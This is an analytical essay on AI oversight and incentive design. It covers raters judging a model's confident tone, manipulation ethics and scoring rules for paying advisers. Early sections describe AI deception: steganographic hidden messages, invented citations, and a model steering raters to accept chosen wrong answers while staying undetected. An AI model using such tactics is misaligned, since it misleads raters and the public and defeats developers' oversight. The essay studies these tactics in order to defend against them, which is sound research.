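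A harder counterexample in the proposal is steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. A reporter could give the answers a person expects and encode the useful facts in choices that seem arbitrary, such as which of two synonyms to use. The machine reader would predict well while the person remained misinformed. A critic could pass its verdict to a simulated rater in the same way, which would be harder to notice than a critique consisting of a colon.

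### When a confident tone is evidence

A good defence of LACIE's authoritative tone is that a rater who trusts it is responding to real evidence if the model sounds sure mainly when it is right. A patient can likewise rely on a doctor's confidence after learning that the doctor hedges only when in doubt. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the fraction of right answers given in that tone divided by the fraction of wrong answers given in it. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that an answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after hearing the tone.

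Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. It uses a firm tone for 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm tone | 480 | 40 | 92% |
| Hedged tone | 120 | 360 | 25% |

A firm tone is 8 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, so it raises the odds of a right answer from 1.5 (600 to 400) to 12, a probability of 92%. A rater who accepts every firm answer and rejects every hedged one gets 84% of verdicts right, compared with 60% for a rater who accepts every answer.

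The ratio was smaller in LACIE's human test, but training still raised it from about 1.1 to about 2.0. People accepted 84% of the untrained model's right answers and 76% of its wrong ones, compared with 81% and 41% for the trained model.

This defence works for tone but not for invented facts. A rater who believes in the imaginary textbook treats the citation as a fact about what experts have written, rather than as a sign that the model is confident. Such a fact might justify a likelihood ratio of 50. With the same starting odds, that would make the rater 99% sure when the model's confidence justifies only 92%.

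### When the same tone misleads

The tone reflects how sure the model is, so its value depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether an answer is right. Suppose that on an unfamiliar subject, the model gets 500 of 1,000 answers right, and uses a firm tone for 400 of the right answers and 300 of the wrong ones. Only 57% of its firm answers are now right. A rater who learned to trust the tone on the old subject still thinks 92% of them are, so the rater accepts all the firm answers, including the 300 wrong ones, and rejects the rest. The rater's accuracy is 60%.

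A proof holds up better in this situation because the rater can still check its steps. A firm tone contains nothing to check.

The tone is even less reliable if the model has some other aim. Suppose that, in the original 1,000 answers, the model aims to get raters to accept ten particular wrong ones. It gives those ten a firm tone and behaves as before on the rest. Raters accept all ten because they have learned from hundreds of honest firm answers to trust that tone. Yet the share of firm answers that are right drops only from 92% to 91%, and raters' overall accuracy from 84% to 83%. A developer could easily attribute such small drops to chance.

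A model could convey its confidence more safely by stating a number than through its manner. Developers can check whether stated probabilities are calibrated, and a rater facing a new subject can discount a stated 92% more deliberately than their own reaction to the model's manner. A model could still lie about its confidence, but honest mistakes would be easier to measure and correct.

### Is it wrong to manipulate someone toward the truth?

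According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Even a nudge that benefits people can seem objectionable, for example when a surgeon gets a patient to agree to an operation by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. A common position is that manipulation is wrong in itself but that other considerations can outweigh this, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use harmless forms of it to smooth over awkward moments.

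*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers a case close to that of a fact-checking assistant. A persuader argues for something she believes is true and justified, and deliberately leaves out a fact that the listener might mistake for strong evidence against it. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Everything the persuader says may be true, but Breakey argues that she still wrongs the listener in three ways: the listener hasn't agreed to the omission, she replaces the listener's reasoning with her own, and she takes away a choice that the listener is entitled to make.

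Manipulating someone toward a true conclusion also has practical drawbacks. The listener may drop the new belief on learning the omitted fact, and the weakness in their reasoning that made the omission tempting remains. If the listener discovers the manipulation, they will trust the persuader less. Breakey also points out that persuaders overestimate how often they are right. During training, the assistant is rewarded only when it leads the rater to the recorded answer. After deployment there is no label to check against, so the excuse that the manipulation leads to the truth depends on the assistant's own judgement.

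The opposing view is that a rater's job is to give correct verdicts, and any method that produces more of them is acceptable. Breakey accepts something like this for jurors and for scientists who test drugs, because they mainly want the right answer and would expect and agree to rules that help them reach it. For instance, courts keep certain evidence about a defendant's past from jurors but tell them that such rules exist.

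That concession could cover raters who know that the assistant selects its evidence and have agreed to work that way. It is a weak defence of inventing facts, since Breakey's cases involve leaving out true information, not adding false information. It also doesn't cover members of the public who later use the assistant. They think they are getting a frank account, but an assistant that learned to steer consenting raters may steer them too. And if developers use raters to check the assistant, the ratings have a purpose beyond accuracy on the training tasks.

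A practice passes Breakey's "sunlight test" if it would still work when the listener understood it. Developers could test this by telling some raters how the assistant persuades. A firm tone could pass, because raters who know that it signals confidence can still use it. But raters who know that the assistant invents textbooks when it is sure would learn no more from an invented citation than from a statement of confidence.

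### Making honest help pay better

An opponent who can object makes tricks riskier even when the conclusion is true. Suppose 95% of raters accept the right answer when the assistant cites an invented textbook and nobody exposes it, but only 30% do after an opponent shows that the book doesn't exist. With the sound proof, 80% accept the answer despite objections. The proof then gets a higher average reward if the opponent exposes the invention more than 23% of the time. An opponent can also supply the inconvenient fact that Breakey's persuader leaves out. But an opponent rewarded for winning has a reason to invent things too, as critics in debate training have done, so it needs the same checks as the assistant.

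Checking every cited fact deals with invented facts more directly. If a message gets no reward whenever a checker finds a false statement in it, a checker that catches only 11% of inventions is enough to make the proof the better choice in the original example. The checker has to catch more when the truth is hard to explain, and would need to catch over 47% if only half of raters could follow the proof. The incentive to invent is therefore greatest on difficult tasks, where citations are probably also hardest to check. Fact checks would also miss "Mike has a hat", an intimidating tone, or a one-sided choice of true facts.

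Showing raters evidence without an argument removes the tone and rhetoric, and in Jain and colleagues' study it avoided over-reliance. But the choice of evidence can still steer them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about purely informational nudges, noting that nutrition labels can steer people toward healthy food by giving them facts about health and none about taste. A developer could use a separate system with no stake in the verdict to gather the evidence. The assistant could then comment on a passage but not hide it.

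A trick that works on only one listener earns less reward when there are several. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had three listener models from different developers finish it. The first model earned a point each time a listener reached its answer, whether or not that answer was right. After this training and separate training on correct answers, a Qwen3 model's average accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. When a hint in the question changed its answer, the model also acknowledged the hint's influence 2.5 percentage points more often. The gains were smaller without several different listeners.

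However, the listeners in that experiment were all language models of similar size, and a trick that fools all of them would still be rewarded. A speaker can also learn where listeners differ. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) rewarded a speaker when one fixed listener identified an image from its description and another did not. When the second listener saw only shades of grey, the speaker learned to describe images by colour alone. It described a photograph of a cyclist with a new bike as "a red and white". Such descriptions left even the first listener much less accurate than before the speaker was trained. The words were ordinary English and suited the images, so a check for strange language would probably have missed the change.

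Some listeners should therefore be held out of the reward calculation. If the training listener's accuracy keeps rising while that of held-out listeners stalls, the assistant is probably learning the training listener's quirks. Lazaridou and colleagues measured pragmatic drift by this kind of gap, between a speaker's own listener and people. The held-out group should include people who have never worked with the assistant. This comparison won't reveal tricks that work on everyone, such as sounding authoritative.

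A more speculative option is to look inside the model. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe proposals for detecting a reporter that predicts what people will believe, for example by training a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity. This approach would be hard to apply to an assistant, because explaining something clearly also requires predicting what the reader will believe.

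Testing raters on cases where the assistant is wrong can catch tricks that the other remedies miss. Developers could have the assistant defend the right answer to one group of raters and a wrong answer to another, using the same style. If 85% of the first group accept the right answer and 15% of the second accept the wrong one, raters are responding to something in the messages that depends on whether the answer is right. If the figures are 90% and 85%, most of the persuasion comes from the style. The test needs some wrong answers that the assistant believes, because the assistant may argue differently when told to defend an answer it considers false.

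Tests for manipulation should measure what people end up believing as well as counting suspicious phrases. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India either talk with an AI model about public policy, finance or health, or read information cards. How often the model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The results also differed between topics and between countries, so a style that doesn't mislead one group of raters could still mislead another.

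## How should advice be paid for when it changes the decision?

An assistant that influences a rater's decision can also determine which outcome anyone sees. Most raters in the experiments so far judged fixed facts. For example, a program works or fails whether or not the rater accepts it, so a developer can compare either verdict with the same label. Decisions often have no such label. If a doctor picks one of two treatments, the patient's progress shows how well that treatment worked, but nobody learns how well the other would have worked.

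Suppose treatment A succeeds 70% of the time and treatment B 10%. The assistant knows this, and the doctor relies on its advice both to choose a treatment and to predict whether it will succeed. If the developer rewards the assistant whenever the doctor's prediction is correct, recommending A and predicting success earns the reward 70% of the time. Recommending B and predicting failure earns it 90% of the time, so rewarding accuracy favours the worse treatment.

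The problem disappears if the developer can observe how every option would have turned out, as Liang and colleagues could in their shopping simulation. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay for advice when only the chosen option's outcome is visible, usually by modelling an expert who advises a decision maker. Their results apply to a model in training if its reward is treated as the payment. These researchers generally assume that the expert tries to maximize the average payment regardless of risk, which is roughly what reinforcement learning trains a model to do with its reward.

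### Why honest forecasts can pay badly

A decision maker could ask for the probability of success and use a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has the highest expected score. A common choice is a symmetric version of the quadratic score. If the expert gives success a probability of q, the score is

1 − 2(y − q)²,

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An honest expert forecasting an action whose true chance of success is p expects to earn

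1 − 2p(1 − p) = p² + (1 − p)².

The expected payment for honest advice is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 for treatment A and 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 for treatment B. Honesty maximizes the adviser's expected payment for each treatment taken separately, but the adviser can expect to earn more from treatment B because its outcome is more predictable.

Suppose the decision maker asks for a forecast for each treatment and picks the one with the higher forecast. The expert can falsely report 5% for A and honestly report 10% for B. The decision maker then chooses B, and the expert expects a payment of 0.82. The false forecast for A doesn't reduce that payment because nobody tries A.

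Other proper scores have the same weakness. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example with the logarithmic score in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Honest forecasts earn an average of −0.69 for the first and −0.56 for the second, so the expert prefers the worse action. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) gives a more extreme case, in which the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under the symmetric quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/m for the best action (0.1 with ten possible outcomes) and 1 for the bad one.

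Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) for a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest reported chance of success. They showed that no scoring rule can then give the expert a positive reason to be honest about every action, because the forecasts for rejected actions are never tested.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives a score that makes honesty about the chosen action strictly best and never rewards lying about the others. If q is the forecast probability that the chosen action succeeds, the expert earns 2q − q² for a success and −q² for a failure. An expert who correctly forecasts certain success therefore earns 1, while one who correctly forecasts certain failure earns 0. This asymmetry is essential because, as Hudson notes, Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric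 score can create the same incentives.

### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash extended the analysis to decision makers who choose partly at random. They showed that if every action has some chance of being taken, a scoring rule exists that gives the expert a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) constructs such a rule by scoring the forecast for the action taken, then dividing the score by the probability of taking that action.

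Let R(a) be the probability of taking action a, and S(a) the expected score of the forecast for it. Each action then contributes

R(a) × S(a) / R(a) = S(a)

to the expert's average payment. The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. In the example, an honest expert averages 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40 whichever treatment the decision maker favours. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the teaching assistant might grade any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to come up, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

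The cost is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks bad.

| Chance of choosing B | Overall success rate | Average payment | Standard deviation of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 1.40 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 67% | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 69.4% | 1.40 | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 69.94% | 1.40 | 30 |

Choosing B less often avoids failures but makes the payment much noisier. If the decision maker chooses B 1% of the time, they multiply any score for B by 100, so the expert receives 98 if B fails and loses 62 if it succeeds. A model trained on such rewards would need many more examples. Hudson makes the same objection, and adds that people may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each option.

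The expert also has to believe that the decision maker will sometimes choose B even when the forecasts show that it is bad. Choosing B then has no benefit except to keep the expert honest, and an expert who doubts that it will happen has no reason to be honest about B. Randomizing might be acceptable for choosing between two web page designs, but a doctor shouldn't give even one patient in a hundred a treatment that looks far worse just to test an adviser.

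### Paying for a recommendation

A decision maker who only needs to find the best action can avoid randomizing by asking for less. The expert recommends one action and forecasts its average payoff, r. The decision maker takes that action, observes the actual payoff, y, and pays the expert

G(r) + G′(r)(y − r),

where G is an increasing, convex function and G′ is its slope. A convex curve bends upwards, so it never falls below a straight line that touches it. Honest advice is then best for the following reasons:

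1. Let μ be the true average payoff of the recommended action. The expert's expected payment is G(r) + G′(r)(μ − r).
2. This is the height, at μ, of the straight line that touches the curve at r. The line never rises above the curve, so the expected payment can't exceed G(μ).
3. An honest forecast, r = μ, earns exactly G(μ). Honesty is therefore the best policy whichever action the expert recommends.
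4. Because G is increasing, the action with the highest average payoff also has the highest G(μ). The expert does best by recommending it.

With G(r) = r², the payment is 2ry − r². If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, this is Othman and Sandholm's score.

| Recommendation | Forecast | Payment for success | Payment for failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (honest) | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
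| A | 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| B | 10% (honest) | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | −0.35 |

The theorem in Oesterheld and Conitzer confirms this formula and shows that, apart from some edge cases, every payment that never rewards dishonesty in this setting has this form. Its conditions are slightly more general because the slope of G only has to be non-negative, but a positive slope gives the expert a strict reason to recommend the best action. A strictly convex G, one with no straight sections, also gives a strict reason to forecast honestly.

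The function r² meets these conditions only when average payoffs are positive. If the best action had an average payoff of 0.5 and the worst had −1, the expert would earn 0.25 for recommending the best and 1 for recommending the worst. Adding a constant to every payoff fixes this, as does using G(r) = e^r, which increases everywhere.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the payment as selling shares in the decision maker's project to the expert. With G(r) = r², the price of a share starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 for each share bought. An expert who thinks the project is worth 0.7 per share keeps buying until the price reaches 0.7, at 1.4 shares. These cost 0.49 in total and return 0.98 on average, leaving a profit of 0.49. The number of shares bought reveals the expert's forecast, and owning shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action.

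The decision maker could also give the expert a fixed number of shares. The expert would still recommend the best action but would have no incentive to forecast its payoff accurately. Rewarding the shopping chatbot with Liang and colleagues' decision score would be this kind of payment.

### What the recommendation payment can't do

An accurate average payoff can leave out information the decision maker wants. Suppose one action always yields 0.5, while another yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. An honest expert earns 0.25 on average for either. A bonus for accurately describing the spread of outcomes would be easier to earn with the predictable action, so the expert would recommend that action even if its average payoff were slightly lower.

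Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem is general. A payment that always makes it best for the expert to recommend the right action can't give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about any feature of the distribution of outcomes except the average payoff. So a patient who wants to know the chance of a particular side effect can't rely on this payment for an honest answer.

The payment also can't depend on how much the advice changed the decision. An expert who talks a doctor out of B and one who confirms the doctor's plan to use A both expect to be paid 0.49. A developer can measure how much advice improved a verdict on a fixed fact, but after a decision, the developer may never learn how the unaided choice would have turned out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest offering larger payments, before any report is made, to experts whose information is expected to be more valuable.

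The decision maker must also be able to put a number on the outcome. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment exists only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences. This condition covers anyone who wants the highest average payoff, but excludes someone who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either for certain, perhaps because the coin seems fairer.

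Hudson points out that many people would struggle to specify these numbers, and that an outcome can change what the decision maker values or reports. An assistant rewarded according to users' reported satisfaction could get a higher reward by recommending something that makes them overstate their satisfaction.

Chen and colleagues also assume that experts already have their information, but the payment does give them some incentive to investigate. An expert who doesn't know which treatment is A and which is B thinks each has a 40% chance of success, so an honest recommendation earns 0.16. Finding out raises this to 0.49, so the expert will do the research if it costs less than 0.33.

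### When the expert has a stake in the decision

An expert with an outside interest may still give bad advice. If the manufacturer of B pays the expert a commission of b whenever a doctor chooses it, the expert earns 0.01 + b from an honest forecast for B and will recommend B if b is more than 0.48. The decision maker could double the expert's payment, which doubles the commission needed to corrupt the advice, or deduct the commission if they know its size.

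*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works out the deduction for a simpler problem, in which the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. A mayor wants to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall instead if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it. It will rain or stay dry whatever the mayor decides, so the mayor can always score the forecast.

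Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%. The forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and the rental is worth 0.2 to the forecaster. Under the quadratic score, 1 − (y − q)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not, an honest forecast earns 0.79 on average. A forecast of 40% earns 0.78 plus the 0.2 benefit, or 0.98. If the mayor deducts 0.2 from the payment whenever the hall is rented, that total falls to 0.78 and the honest forecast earns more. Boutilier proves that when the decision maker knows the expert's benefit from the decision, every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus that benefit.

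The expert also has to be willing to take part. Suppose the mayor would rent the hall without any forecast, and the rental is worth 2 to the forecaster. The forecaster would get 2 by saying nothing and 0.79, after the deduction, by forecasting honestly, so the mayor would have to pay at least 1.21 more to get the forecast. Experts who have small stakes or want the same decision as the decision maker are therefore cheaper to consult.

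A rough estimate of the stake still helps. If the mayor deducts only 0.15, renting the hall leaves the forecaster with an extra 0.05. Misstating the probability by d lowers the expected score by d², so the forecaster gains from lying only if the honest forecast is within about 22 percentage points of the threshold. Without any deduction, the range is about 45 points. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind and shows that they also limit the harm to the decision maker, who loses little from the wrong choice when the true probability is close to the threshold.

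Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the expert's own interests. They show that no payment can guarantee honest reports in their setting, and that the decision maker must trade off the reports' influence, the budget and the possible manipulation. In the mayor's problem without a deduction, the range in which the expert gains by lying shrinks from 45 points to 32 when the quadratic score is doubled, but the cost also doubles. The same paper proves that the quadratic score minimizes manipulation in the worst case.

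### Experts who compete

Using several experts can create new incentives to steer the decision. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts take turns revising public forecasts of how each possible action would turn out. The decision maker then takes the action with the best forecast and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast for that action.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because only the solar forecast improved. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an average of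 2/9 under the symmetric quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast.

The asymmetric score doesn't solve the problem in a market. In another example from Othman and Sandholm, the market gives two actions success rates of 80% and 30%. A trader agrees with the first rate but thinks the second should be 75%. Correcting it earns money only if the decision maker takes the second action, so the trader reports 81% for that action. The trader gains even though the decision maker now picks the worse action.

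Hudson proposes paying experts for their accuracy relative to their rivals. With two experts, each receives their own symmetric quadratic score for the action taken, minus the other's. If they agree, both get 0 whatever the decision maker does, so they no longer earn more from a predictable failure than from an uncertain success. The decision maker also follows an "optimistic" rule of believing the more favourable forecast for each action and then choosing the action that looks best.

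An expert can profit from another expert's lie by reporting honestly. Suppose both experts claim that treatment A has a 5% chance of success, so the decision maker chooses B and each expert earns 0. If one switches to an honest 70%, the decision maker chooses A, and the honest expert earns about 0.85 because the other's forecast is 65 points too low. Now suppose both claim that B has a 90% chance. If one switches to an honest 10%, the optimistic decision maker still chooses B because of the other expert's 90% forecast, and the honest expert earns 1.28.

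Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning any set of forecasts that no expert can profitably change alone. Unlike the recommendation payment, this method doesn't require a numerical value for each outcome, only that the decision maker know which set of chances is preferable. Like ordinary debate, it is zero-sum, but the payment depends on the observed outcome instead of a judge's opinion.

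The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. If one expert knows more than another, an expert can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of success and option B has 60%. Both experts know A's chance, but only the first knows B's, and the second believes it is 30%. If both report what they believe, the decision maker chooses A and each expert gets 0. If the first reports 71% for B, the decision maker chooses B. The exaggeration lowers the first expert's score by about 0.02, but the rival's error adds 0.18, for a net gain of about 0.16. The decision maker's chance of success falls from 70% to 60%.

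The optimistic rule may also be hard to stick to, since it means ignoring the less favourable forecast when experts disagree. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works when there are two experts and the decision maker wants the highest average payoff. In toy experiments, training models on the zero-sum score improved both the accuracy of their forecasts and the resulting decisions. This training could also remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. The experiments don't establish how the method would work for advisers with very different knowledge.

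### Recommendations in ordinary language

A written recommendation usually combines a proposal with forecasts, evidence and caveats. A person or model has to interpret it and later judge whether the advice was good, and may be influenced by how it was written. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes letting advice influence the decision but not the label that determines the adviser's payment.

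For example, a company hiring a provider to move its software to a new system could have a single language model read the proposals, choose a provider, judge the finished work and set the payment. A persuasive proposal could then both win the contract and make poor work look successful. Della Penna separates these steps and bases payment on evidence from outside the provider's report, such as hidden tests, records of the work or a later audit. *FindTheFlaws* lacked this separation because its clinicians read GPT-4's argument before labelling its answers.

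The separation is rarely perfect, and the paper calculates how much influence a payment can tolerate. Honest advice remains best if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more honest advice earns than dishonest advice when the adviser can't influence the label, and D is the adviser's outside interest in the decision. L is the most the payment can change when the label changes, and ε is the most the adviser's report can shift the probability of any set of labels. The factor of 2 appears because the adviser's influence on the label can raise the payment for dishonest advice by up to Lε and lower the payment for honest advice by up to the same amount.

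For the choice between recommending A and B, the payment 2ry − r² gives γ = 0.48, and L is at most 2. Suppose the expert's commission for B is 0.2. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.40, so recommending A is still best. With ε = 0.10, it is 0.60 and the guarantee fails. Tripling the payment restores the guarantee, because γ rises to 1.44 and the right-hand side to 1.40. With ε = 0.15, no increase is enough, because 2Lε already exceeds γ and both grow in proportion to the payment. A larger payment can outweigh an outside interest, but it also increases the reward for influencing the label.

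Random audits can reduce that influence. If a developer uses an independent label for half the cases, the effective ε falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and a larger payment can work again. When labels are complex, testing whether the label changes with the adviser's wording isn't enough to certify that ε is small. Della Penna recommends building the limit into the evaluator instead.

When advisers share much of the same information, paying each of them according to a final record based on all their reports weakens the incentive to be honest. One adviser's honesty makes little difference to the record, and the incentive shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. The developer can avoid this by paying each adviser according to a record based only on the other advisers' reports.

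An independent label doesn't by itself stop an adviser from choosing which outcome the label will describe. Della Penna lets the developer's scoring method determine γ, the advantage of honest advice, and acknowledges that recommendations are harder to score when only the chosen action's outcome is visible. Even if a perfectly independent auditor records whether the treatment worked, the symmetric quadratic score gives more for an honest forecast about B (0.82) than for one about A (0.58). With the same audit, the payment 2ry − r² reverses this order, giving 0.01 for B and 0.49 for A.
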